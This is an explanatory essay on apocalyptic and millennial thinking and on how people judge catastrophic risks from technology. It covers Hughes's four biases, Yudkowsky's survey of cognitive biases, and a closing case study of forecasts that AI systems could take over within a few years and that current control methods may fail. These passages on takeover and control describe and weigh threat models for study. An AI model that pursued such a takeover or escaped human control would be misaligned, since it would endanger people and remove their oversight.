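# Apocalyptic thinking and the judgement of catastrophic risks from technology

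## What catastrophic risk and millennialism mean

Apocalyptic thinking is the expectation that the world, or the present order of human society, will soon end in catastrophe. It is more than two thousand years old. People used the book of Daniel, a popular Jewish text of the second century BCE, to predict the fall of the Roman Empire. Revelation, a Christian text of the late first century CE, says that "the time is near". CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, describes similar themes in Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism, and adds that people have kept applying Daniel and Revelation to their own times up to the present century.

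Every such prediction whose date has passed has been wrong. Joshua Mhlakela, a South African pastor, said that Jesus had told him in a vision that he would come for his church on 23 and 24 September 2025. The claim spread through hundreds of TikTok videos, according to The Nightly's *If you’re reading this, the rapture probably didn’t happen. (Again.)*. Scientists have also made a failed prediction. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen explained that the exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and that the formula had an error of five and a half years either way. But the paper was a serious attempt to extrapolate population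 growth, which has since slowed.

Some technologies could kill a large part of humanity. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) review the estimates for nuclear war. Xia and colleagues estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion, as smoke in the upper atmosphere dims the sun and causes famine. Another team expects less soot and milder effects. Even so, anyone who hears that a new technology may bring disaster has to weigh the very poor record of past warnings of the end against the fact that people now have more powerful means of causing it.

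*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, covers both catastrophic risk and millennialism. Several chapters on how people think about such dangers come before the chapters on asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence and other dangers. The introduction defines the terms that much of the later literature uses.

### Global catastrophic and existential risks

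The editors deliberately define a global catastrophic risk loosely, as a danger that could do serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region of the world escaped. They don't specify where the threshold lies between these figures. Global catastrophes have happened many times by this definition, and the editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of the Great Leap Forward in China.

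They describe how severe a risk is with three variables. Scope is how many people (and other beings that matter morally) a disaster would affect. Intensity is how badly it would affect them, and probability is how likely the disaster is, according to the best judgement possible on current evidence.

Scope and intensity make a grid. Scope runs up the side, from personal through local and global to trans-generational, which includes all the generations that could come to exist. Intensity runs along the bottom, from imperceptible through endurable to terminal, where "terminal" means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. The loss of one hair is personal and imperceptible, a stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable. The Spanish flu is global and endurable, since most people lived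 through it, while a warming of the planet by a thousandth of a degree is global and imperceptible. Global catastrophic risks fill the four cells at the upper right, which have global or trans-generational scope and endurable or terminal intensity. The sorting is rough, since genocide appears in the local row, outside those four cells, yet the editors list the Nazi genocides among past global catastrophes, presumably because of the number of dead.

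Existential risks belong in the corner cell, which is both trans-generational and terminal. An existential risk is one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its quality of life. Extinction is the obvious case, but the editors also count totalitarianism as potentially existential. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if everyone survived. Because nobody could recover from an existential disaster and learn from it, precautions have to come beforehand. How much worse such a disaster would be than a catastrophe that killed half of humanity is as much an ethical question as a factual one. Bostrom and Ćirković say the answer depends heavily on how much weight one gives to people who might live in the future.

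Later writers have adjusted these terms. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) also counts as a global catastrophe a sudden disaster that governments and the private sector together cannot control, or a failure of the critical systems on which civilisation depends. It suggests separating the risk of extinction from existential risk, because the wider term rests on assumptions about which futures are desirable. This complaint is fair, since people who agree about what would kill everyone may still disagree about what would ruin the future of the survivors.

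### Technologies without a track record

Bostrom and Ćirković thought that the likeliest global catastrophes all arise from human activity, especially from industry and advanced technology. Nuclear weapons are the familiar case. Three newer fields worried them as well:

- Artificial intelligence. The concern is with superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human reasoning and pursues goals that its makers chose or specified badly.
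- Synthetic biology, the design of new biological devices and microbes. By 2008 researchers had already built the polio virus from chemicals that anyone could buy, and had recreated the extinct virus of the Spanish flu.
- Nanotechnology, in the particular sense of molecular manufacturing: hypothetical factories that would assemble objects molecule by molecule, weapons and further factories among them.

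In 2008 the editors put the present risk from superintelligence and from molecular manufacturing at virtually zero, because neither existed, but said the future risk could be extreme. Molecular manufacturing is still undeveloped, while AI and biology have advanced. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a 2023 open letter in which many leading technologists ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a 2024 call by leading biologists to halt work towards "mirror bacteria". The molecules of these organisms would be mirror images of those in all existing life, and the biologists fear that neither predators nor immune systems could stop them.

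We cannot work out how likely any of these catastrophes is from statistics alone. If the record showed that asteroid impacts come on average once in a thousand years, with no trend, a scientist could assign a probability of about 0.1% to an impact next year. Astronomers have now traced the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the chance that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. For engineered diseases, there are no comparable data with which to settle disagreements between estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an engineered disease causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 30. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study biological risks, call extinction from such a cause extremely unlikely, though they do not rule it out.

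ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins trace the difficulty to three sources: some events are extremely rare, some developments have no precedent, and some scenarios involve several dangers that affect one another. For the unprecedented developments, they write, researchers must draw mainly on experts' subjective judgement. Bostrom and Ćirković had accepted this in 2008. They thought it "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks that rigorous methods can handle, since that would leave out many of the largest. They also thought that "scientific" and "speculative" risks differ only by degree, in how far analysis can get. This seems right, but when estimates rest on judgement instead of data, anything that distorts the judgement also distorts the estimates.

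### Millennialism

Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will perish and a perfect one will take its place. The idea is very old, and it may distort how people judge catastrophic risks. The word comes from the Latin for "thousand", after the passage in Revelation in which Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years. In everyday speech an apocalypse is just a very large disaster, but millennialists usually expect it to lead to something better, at least for the righteous.

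Millennial belief also exists outside Christianity, and outside religion. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) lists the Muslim expectation of the Mahdi, a messianic ruler, and Buddhist movements that awaited Maitreya, the next Buddha. It also includes secular movements, and mentions the long-running discussion of similarities between millennial movements and both communism and Nazism. Some millennial movements have themselves caused catastrophes. Chinese rebels who mixed Buddhist and Christian millennial ideas fought the Taiping Rebellion in the mid-nineteenth century, and Bostrom and Ćirković list it among the disasters that killed more than ten million people.

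Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion, distinguishes several forms of millennialism. Catastrophic millennialists believe the present order must fall before anything better can come. Progressive millennialists work to improve society step by step, often believing that a divine plan guides them. Wessinger also describes an "avertive" form, whose adherents think people can escape the catastrophe if they respond in the right way. This last form complicates any comparison between prophets and risk researchers, because people campaigning to prevent a pandemic also warn of a disaster and tell others how to avoid it. That resemblance alone does not show that a warning is religious or mistaken.

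### What a charge of bias requires

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement. It pushes many people's answers in the same direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. Calling a judgement biased implies that it differs from the correct one, so anyone who does so should explain what the correct judgement would be.

Errors in judging probability are sometimes easy to show. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on sixty of them, the weather records show that the forecaster is overconfident. Logic can also supply the standard, since two events can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. For human extinction, there is no record of outcomes to check against, and there could not be one, because nobody would be left to keep it. A person who seems far too frightened of engineered viruses, or far too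 calm about them, may only have a different view of the evidence.

For decisions under uncertainty a common standard is expected value, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed over all outcomes:

expected value = (probability 1 × value 1) + (probability 2 × value 2) + …

Bostrom and Ćirković use the example of a cave that may contain a lion. Suppose a dry night in an empty cave is worth 10 points to a traveller, meeting the lion is worth −5,000, and sleeping outside is worth 0. If the chance of a lion is 1 in 100, the expected value of going in is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−5,000) = −40.1. The traveller should stay outside, even though the cave is empty 99 times out of 100. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected value would be about +5 and the traveller should go in. The two choices have equal expected value when the chance of a lion is roughly 1 in 500.

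A traveller who stays out and learns in the morning that there was no lion has made no mistake. The risk lay in not knowing whether a lion was there, and it was reasonable to act on that risk. Whether the caution was excessive depends on how probable a lion was, given the evidence the night before, and how bad it would be to meet one. Disputes about catastrophic risk are mostly over these two quantities. Baum (2009) writes in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* that risk is generally the product of probability and magnitude, so a catastrophe of low probability may still be a substantial risk.

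Expected value is a disputed standard too. Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer who contributed a chapter to the 2008 book, objects that a single average can be too constraining, and that decision makers often prefer to look at moderate and extreme losses separately. A deeper problem is that someone has to decide how much each outcome matters. If the lives of all possible future people count in full, even a minute chance of extinction can outweigh almost anything else, and critics cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins fear that such reasoning draws attention away from people who are suffering now. Someone who rejects the calculation for that reason has a moral disagreement with those who accept it, and it would be wrong to call that disagreement a cognitive bias.

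### The arguments in the 2008 volume

Two contributors make the book's main arguments about bias. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, the sociologist James Hughes describes the characteristic biases of millennialism and looks for them in modern talk about technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote the survey of cognitive biases, which applies findings from psychology and economics to very large risks. Bostrom and Ćirković agree with Hughes that the idea of a cataclysmic ending often brings out peculiar habits of thought, and they write that scientists and policy advisers in the field ought to know each of the effects Yudkowsky covers.

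The editors argue that attention is scarce and precautions are expensive, so people have to compare dangers to decide where effort should go. Those who study each risk alone may fixate on the one or two that have caught the imagination of the public or of experts at the time, and miss others that are worse or easier to reduce. They may also guard against one danger in a way that creates another. As an example of uneven attention, the editors cite the influenza of 1918–1919, which killed at least 20 to 50 million people. Most people barely remember it compared with the First World War, which directly killed roughly 19 million.

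There are three competing views on what this means for warnings about technology. Hughes holds that apocalyptic thinking distorts judgement by encouraging false hope, false dread, passivity and faith in a saviour. Yudkowsky's survey supports the view that ordinary errors of judgement lead people to neglect the largest risks. The third view is that warnings of technological doom are religion in secular form. Hughes mentions this view when he describes the dismissal of such talk as "millennial hysteria".

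## The view that apocalyptic thinking distorts judgement in four directions

By 2008, two decades of research had shown that how dangerous people think handguns or nuclear power are depends partly on their personality and culture. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes proposes that "a different and deeper set of cognitive biases" operates when the future of the whole species is at stake, and he traces these biases to millennialism. He starts with the history of religion, sorting believers by what they expect and what they think people can do about it. He then finds the same patterns in modern writing about technology, and ends with four errors to watch for and a way to catch them.

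### Three attitudes to human action

Christian theologians disagree about how the thousand-year reign described in Revelation will come about. Scholars distinguish three positions, which differ in the role they give people in ending the bad times and bringing the good ones. Hughes thinks the same three positions occur in Buddhism and in secular politics.

Premillennialists expect everything to get much worse before the millennium makes it better, and most of them think nobody can change the date or the outcome. They believe the best they can do is save as many souls as possible before the end. The Millerites, who followed the American lay scholar William Miller in the nineteenth century, read the events of their day as steps in a timeline set out in Revelation. The end did not come on the dates they predicted, but their movement helped to inspire the Seventh-day Adventists and the Jehovah's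 Witnesses, who still flourish. Classical Marxists are the secular example. They expect capitalism and new technology to impoverish workers all over the world, wipe out their old identities and institutions, and so drive them into a single revolutionary movement. In their view, revolutionaries only explain this impersonal process to the workers and hurry it along.

Amillennialists believe that the good age has already begun, in some movement or institution, even though bad things still happen. The early Church adopted this position from Augustine and declared premillennialism a heresy. On this view, the millennium is the Church's slow work in the hearts of believers, and nobody should try to calculate when Christ will return. The founder of the Oneida Community, a commune in New York State from 1848 to 1881, taught that the Second Coming had happened in 70 CE, so its members lived as if they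 were already in the Kingdom of Heaven and gave up monogamy and private property. The secular amillennialists were communists abroad who believed that Stalin's Soviet Union or Mao's China was a paradise that all humanity would eventually share.

Postmillennialists think people have to build the good age themselves. Some of the Protestants who campaigned against slavery and alcohol believed they were preparing the world for Christ. Leninists held a secular version of this view. They believed history was more or less certain to end in communism, but that the workers might take centuries to reach it unless a revolutionary party led them.

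Marxism appears under all three headings because Hughes classifies people by their attitude to action, not by their doctrine. Two Marxists may agree on every prediction about capitalism and still disagree about whether a party must do anything. Wessinger's catastrophic and progressive forms of millennialism correspond roughly to the premillennial and postmillennial types, but Hughes has no type that matches her avertive form, which would include anyone who warns about a technology in order to stop it.

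### Saviours, good endings and bad endings

Believers who think that action matters may place their hopes in a leader or in violence. Hughes calls a movement messianic if it centres on a leader or group, and millenarian if its members think they can bring about the good age by smashing the old order, as many peasant rebels did in fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Europe. The two often go together, and men who claimed to be Maitreya led many millenarian uprisings in China. Secular heroes attract similar legends. George Washington was said to be incapable of lying, and Mao's admirers saw him as a modern Moses who led his people on a Long March.

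Believers also differ in the ending they expect. Hughes uses "utopianism" to mean the belief that history is bound to end well, which includes the Enlightenment's faith in inevitable progress. Apocalypticism is the expectation that history is heading for a cataclysm or will end. Most millennial movements are utopian, though they may expect terrible troubles first, because people will do more for the promise of something better than for a certain bad end. Even in the Norse story of Ragnarok, in which gods and humans are defeated and the earth perishes, a new earth rises and a few survivors live on in peace.

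Stories in which everything ends badly, with no better world afterwards, became popular only in more secular times. The imagined cause was at first nuclear weapons, and people have since added environmental destruction, plagues and asteroids.

Millennial hopes have also done good. Hughes counts the American civil rights movement among those that drew on them, and argues that such hopes gave people a reason to take risks together when success was unlikely. These movements did best when they pursued worldly aims by human means. The Ghost Dance of the Sioux, which relied on supernatural help, ended in disaster.

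### The same patterns in writing about technology

In the years before 2008, several well-known technologists published predictions of enormous change within a few decades. Hughes reads them as a new kind of millennialist. He borrows the labels "Heaven" and "Hell" from the journalist Joel Garreau, who used them for two scenarios of technology's future.

Both scenarios are based on the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used this name for the moment when technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones. Those minds could design still better ones, progress would speed up beyond control, and nobody today can predict what would follow. Hughes credits Vinge with coining the term and reports his forecast as 2023. But Vinge quotes an earlier remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about "some essential singularity"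 in human history, and writes that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The difference in dates matters when counting failed prophecies, because a forecast for 2023 has already failed but Vinge's range is still open.

The best-known Heaven scenario is that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts the Singularity for 2045. He starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months, and argues that progress in genetics, miniaturisation and telecommunications accelerates in the same way. He expects trillions of tiny robots in the brain to extend human minds, and people eventually to move their minds into machines. Some writers call the event the "Techno-rapture" because early adopters would live for ever and the rest might not. Kurzweil insists that the trends have continued through wars, plagues and depressions.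 Historians of technology reply that he leaves out the trends that stalled because designs failed or people were slow to adopt them.

Hughes overstates Kurzweil's optimism when he calls him "uniformly utopian and enthusiastic". Kurzweil once gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a risk of almost one half, so he has not overlooked the danger.

The roboticist Hans Moravec is harder to place at either pole. He expects robots to supersede the human race and calls them our children. He thinks some people may join them by moving into machines, and that those who stay too long on Earth are likely to be "eaten", with their matter and energy put to other uses. Hughes sees the whole Christian story in this future, with salvation for an elect and damnation for late adopters. But whether the future Moravec describes is good depends on whether one is glad to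 be succeeded by robots, so two readers who accept all his predictions could still disagree about whether that future is utopian.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was one reader who was not glad. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argues that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier weapons because their products, such as a released virus or a self-copying machine, can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large facilities, while the new technologies may need only knowledge, so a small group or a single person could cause a catastrophe. Companies develop these technologies for profit and have little reason to publicise the dangers.

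Joy considers whether humanity could leave the Earth, but most people would stay behind and the danger might follow those who left. Humanity could also build defences, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the living world, but it might attack what it was meant to protect. That leaves what he calls relinquishment, which means not developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

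Hughes calls Joy an "apostate" who has crossed from Heaven to Hell while keeping most of the old creed. Joy and Kurzweil agree on which technologies are coming and roughly when, and disagree only about the outcome. In 2005 they issued a joint statement condemning the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they regarded as a recipe for a weapon. They called for scientific organisations to agree on limits to such publications and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. A year later, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the published genome to develop a vaccine against the strain. The vaccine does not prove that publication was wise, since it does not make misuse of the genome less likely, but it is a benefit that Joy and Kurzweil had left out of their warning.

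Hughes adds that the two, as entrepreneurs, distrust regulation. That is hard to reconcile with Joy's essay, in which he calls for an inspection regime like those for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale". Joy also wants scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so harms them greatly. He accepts that these measures would reduce privacy and commercial secrecy. He writes that he is not a Luddite, and that it is not yet too late to change course.

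The sharper disagreement is between Joy and Vinge, over whether anyone can stop such technologies at all. Vinge argues that the economic and military advantages of each advance are so great that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Joy offers biological weapons as a counterexample. The United States gave up its programme unconditionally after realising that the weapons would be hard to create but easy for others to copy, and an international ban followed in 1972. The example is weaker than Joy supposes, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly continued its own programme. Still, readers can judge this argument by looking at incentives and inspections, without asking whether either man resembles a prophet.

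### The four biases

Hughes derives four "dysfunctional manifestations" of millennialism from these cases. Utopian optimism, which he calls the manic error, and apocalyptic pessimism, which he calls the depressive one, concern how things will end. The other two concern people's power over the outcome. Fatalist passivity is the belief that no human action can affect it, and messianism is the conviction that particular people, groups or projects have a unique role in securing a good one.

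A person can make one error of each sort at once. Someone who trusts technological progress to carry on through any war or depression is both a utopian and a fatalist. Someone who thinks humanity is doomed unless one small team succeeds combines pessimism with messianism. Four years after the chapter appeared, Hughes called the Singularity Institute messianic. Yudkowsky was trying to work out there how to build a "friendly" superintelligence. Hughes thought the institute's members were hoping to build a god that would protect them from other machines, and he called this magical thinking. Whether it was a mistake depends on whether the first superintelligence will decide everything that follows, because if it does, the few people who design it do have an unusual role.

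Hughes does no arithmetic, but a simple version of the expected-value calculation shows what each error would do to a decision. The benefit of acting against a danger is

benefit = (chance of disaster if nobody acts − chance of disaster if people act) × harm

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10% if nobody acts and 6% if people do, and that the disaster would kill a billion people. Acting then saves 40 million lives on average. An optimist who puts the two chances at 1% and 0.6% expects to save only 4 million. A pessimist who puts them at 50% and 30% expects to save 200 million, and will spend far too much. A fatalist may correctly put the first chance at 10% but believe the second is also 10%, and so see no benefit in acting. A messianist may get both chances right but credit the whole reduction to one project, and so underfund the others that contribute to it.

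Two of these errors make people do too little, which critics who quote Hughes against alarmists often miss. The abstract of *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* describes biases to "over- or under-estimate catastrophic risks", and Hughes suggests that governments may have had too little apocalyptic anxiety about new infectious diseases. Pessimists can also fail to act if they are fatalists.

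Joy gives an example of complacency from his own life. In the 1980s he read *Engines of Creation*, in which the engineer Eric Drexler described a future of abundance through nanotechnology. The book gave him "a sense of calm". If such progress was more or less inevitable, he felt less need to solve problems in the present and thought he might as well enjoy life. When he reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. This is one man's recollection, but remembering the hopeful parts of a forecast and forgetting most of its warnings fits what Hughes describes.

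Hughes also grants that an extreme view can be correct. He writes that apocalyptic anxiety during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was "entirely warranted", and that optimism about a new world order was understandable when the Cold War ended. He names Gandhi and Einstein as individuals who did have a unique role in history. Humanity would be completely powerless if a burst of gamma rays from colliding neutron stars struck the Earth. Each of the four errors can therefore look just like a correct belief, and telling them apart requires examining the danger itself.

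### Symptoms and remedy

The main sign Hughes gives that millennial thinking has gone wrong is contempt for politics. Optimists see no need for public action, fatalists see no use in it, and even messianists want public approval of their mission more than support for a policy. He thinks they all underrate what people can achieve by organising and changing what governments do.

People who dismiss democratic politics as too slow and uncertain for the emergency may resort to violence or accept an authoritarian ruler who promises quick, decisive action.

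Apocalyptic thinking also leads people to divide the world into friends and enemies. If humanity's future is at stake, anyone who obstructs the right outcome seems to be condemning everyone. Former allies with slightly different views may seem worse than open opponents, because they can mislead other believers. Hughes points out that this division drives away people who could have helped. He recommends rules for a whole field of technology rather than campaigns against particular scientists or firms, since any firm may contribute to both good and bad results.

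He proposes a kind of "historically informed cognitive therapy" for people who think about catastrophic risks. They would learn what millennial movements have looked like, then ask whether they are ignoring other possible outcomes, or other analyses of the same facts, that would make them less elated, despairing, passive or devoted to a saviour. He does not ask them to give up millennial feeling altogether, because few people could and because its energy can push slow institutions into taking precautions, as he thinks it did before the Y2K computer bug.

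A Mormon blogger tried the remedy within weeks of reading the chapter... and left a record of how it works in practice.

*James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), a blog post, puts each of the four errors into Mormon terms. The blogger answers utopian optimism with scriptural warnings that the millennium will not be the end of evil, fatalism with scriptural precedent for treating dark prophecies as warnings that people can heed, and messianism with the teaching that all are called to act as saviours. These corrections are sensible and came easily to someone inside the tradition, but they all rest on scripture. The blogger questioned the four attitudes without looking at any evidence about what is likely to happen, and the remedy as Hughes states it does not prevent this.

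### One forecast and the four questions

A recent forecast about AI is a harder test of the remedy. In November 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano lectured in Toronto on three consecutive nights. He had led safety work at OpenAI and at the US AI Safety Institute, and had just joined OpenAI's board. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

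Christiano also estimated the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his three-year figure as close to one half if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a separate estimate of a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If the two one-year figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply about a 30% chance (0.10 ÷ 0.33) that such a system, once it existed, would take over within the year.

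Part of this grim forecast may be too optimistic. Christiano thinks that no current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope, in Patel's summary, is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, which means relying on the same machines that create the danger. That might work, but Hughes would ask what happens if it doesn't.

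*Is it too pessimistic?* Hughes would look for neglected alternatives here, and there is one in the claim about control methods. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three would fail for the same reason, the chance would stay at 40%. So a critic could usefully ask how far the methods share their weaknesses. The mood of the news coverage doesn't help readers judge whether 10% is too high. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, called the messages from Toronto "chilling", which only describes how a forecast feels.

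Christiano's three-year figure is clearly not fatalistic, because it depends on what the companies do and he wants them to change course. He said of their work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now", and he wants the pause to last until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. The most helpful addition would be a second three-year figure for the case in which the companies do act. The difference between the two figures would show how much he thinks action can achieve.

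*Is it messianic?* Christiano addresses his demand to a handful of companies, and he sits on the board of one of them. Hughes would ask what legislators and voters could do, and whether the plan relies too much on a few people behaving well. But these companies build the systems, so any plan to slow the work has to involve them.

The exercise reveals two weak points: the reliance on AI to solve the problem and the uncertainty about whether different methods fail together. It also shows that Christiano is not being fatalistic. But the four questions can't determine whether the 10% figure should instead be 0.1% or 40%. That would take evidence about what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

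### Testing the argument

Hughes would accept much of this. He writes that he does not aim to judge the accuracy of the forecasts, and that people who agree on the four biases may disagree about whether a particular assessment shows them. This is a large concession, because a charge of bias needs a standard of correct judgement and Hughes offers none. He does not estimate any risk, so he cannot say how much anyone has overestimated or underestimated it. He can show that Kurzweil's story resembles the Rapture, but to show that the resemblance distorted Kurzweil's judgement, he would need evidence that people with millennial attitudes go wrong more often than others who have the same information, or more often in a particular direction. The chapter contains no measurements, though later researchers have measured similar attitudes in a survey.

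The category is also too broad. Hughes starts from a strict definition of millennialism, which includes the coming of a redeemer. Joy does not fit it, because he expects neither a redeemer nor a perfect world. Vinge does not fit it well either, since he thinks the world after the Singularity could be "pretty bad". To include them, Hughes has to loosen the definition until it covers both belief in inevitable progress and belief in a final catastrophe. He even remarks that long-term apocalypticism is "in a sense" the dominant scientific worldview, because most scientists think no intelligent life can survive the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will be left. Since the label then applies both to the Millerites' beliefs and to a prediction based on thermodynamics, applying it to a belief does not show whether that belief is well founded.

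Almost any strong view of the future fits one of the scheme's four biases. Great confidence in a good outcome looks utopian, great fear looks apocalyptic, a low estimate of human influence looks fatalist, and a high estimate of one group's influence looks messianic. Someone who thinks that things could go well or badly, and that many people have some influence on the result, shows none of the four. The scheme therefore favours moderate opinions, which are a reasonable starting point when evidence is thin but a bad one during something like the Cuban missile crisis. Hughes allows for such exceptions, but we can identify them only by looking at the evidence.

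Hughes's list of symptoms also reflects his politics. He was a director of the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, and he argued there for a social-democratic programme against its libertarian members. Many of the writers he criticises lean libertarian. When he treats distrust of government action as a sign of millennial dysfunction, he uses his own side's view as the standard of sound judgement. He may be right that Kurzweil and others underrate politics. But the claim that regulators will be too slow to control a new technology should be tested against how they have dealt with earlier technologies.

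## The view that people neglect the largest risks

Hughes did not measure the four distortions he described, but the case that people neglect the largest risks starts from measurements. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked thousands of people questions with known answers and recorded the biases in their answers. They call the rules of thumb that produce these biases heuristics. Yudkowsky applies these findings to extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He thinks hardly anyone would choose to destroy the world, so "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake".

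People sometimes ask Yudkowsky why so few are doing anything about an existential risk if it is real. He answers that several well-documented errors of judgement would produce inaction even if it were. The experiments that document these errors compare people's judgements with a standard of correctness that Hughes lacked, such as death statistics or the rules of probability. Yudkowsky himself extends each finding to extinction, and some of these inferences are much firmer than others.

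### Dangers without examples

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people think the opposite because words that begin with R are easier to recall.

The same shortcut affects estimates of risk. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. According to Yudkowsky, the participants knew roughly which causes kill many people, but they greatly overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many, and they ranked homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer. Two members of the same team, Combs and Slovic, then tallied the deaths reported in two newspapers. The participants' errors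 closely followed the newspapers' selective coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. These correlations do not prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting.

Availability makes people too calm about floods. Many people refuse flood insurance even when a subsidy brings the price far below the average loss it would cover. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that people on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their experience", and treat the worst recent flood as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees can add to the problem by stopping the small floods, so that people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The rare flood that gets through can then do so much damage that the average yearly loss goes up.

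Experience is a poor guide whenever most of the harm comes from rare events. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. Its expected value is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −$10.20, yet about two-thirds of the people who tried it twenty times would never see a loss.

Extinction is the extreme case, because it has never happened to humanity and would leave no one to remember it. The closest humanity has come may have been the eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE, which on one reading of the genetic evidence left only a few thousand people alive, but that was long before anyone could record it in writing. People who treat the worst recorded disaster as the upper limit will therefore leave out extinction.

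Availability is a good reason to expect people to neglect dangers nobody can picture, but a weaker one for AI, which people have seen in so many films. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as though they were historical cases, and by his own account of availability this should make a robot uprising seem more likely. He also points to anchoring, the pull of a starting number on later estimates. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 15 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and what they thought the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 15 and 45% among those who saw 65. If a random number has this much influence, a two-hour film may have more. But somebody saves the world in most films, so even fiction about doom may reassure people.

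### Numbers too large to feel

In the best-known test of scope neglect, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked three separate groups what they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*). The average answers, as Yudkowsky reports them, were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only 10% more to protect a hundred times as many birds.

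Most households could not afford to raise their offers in strict proportion to the number of birds, because someone who offers $80 for 2,000 would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000. But a limited budget does not explain why people offered no more for 20,000 birds than for 2,000.

People also respond weakly to the number of human lives at stake. Carson and Mitchell raised the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, and the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. (Yudkowsky gives the higher risk as 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The unit is probably wrong, since that would be more than a quarter of all deaths in the United States, but the ratio is the same in any unit.) Baron and Greene varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect.

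Kahneman and colleagues think the answers come from a mental image. A reader pictures one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and the feeling this evokes largely settles the price. The number adds only a little. Another team found evidence that people respond to deaths on a roughly logarithmic scale, which can be written as

concern = a + b × log₁₀(deaths)

where a and b are constants. On this scale, going from 10 million deaths to 100 million adds b, exactly as much as going from 10 deaths to 100. A tenfold larger catastrophe, in Yudkowsky's words, "adds one more zero on paper".

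Exxon paid for the bird study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. The company expected claims for damages based on surveys of this kind, and evidence that people's answers do not depend on the size of the harm would help its case. Desvousges has since written that he expected the survey to pass an easy test and that the result surprised him. The team's companion study, which compared small oil spills with all spills, had similar results. In 1993 a panel of experts convened by the US ocean agency decided that anyone using such a survey to claim damages must show that the answers rise with the size of the harm.

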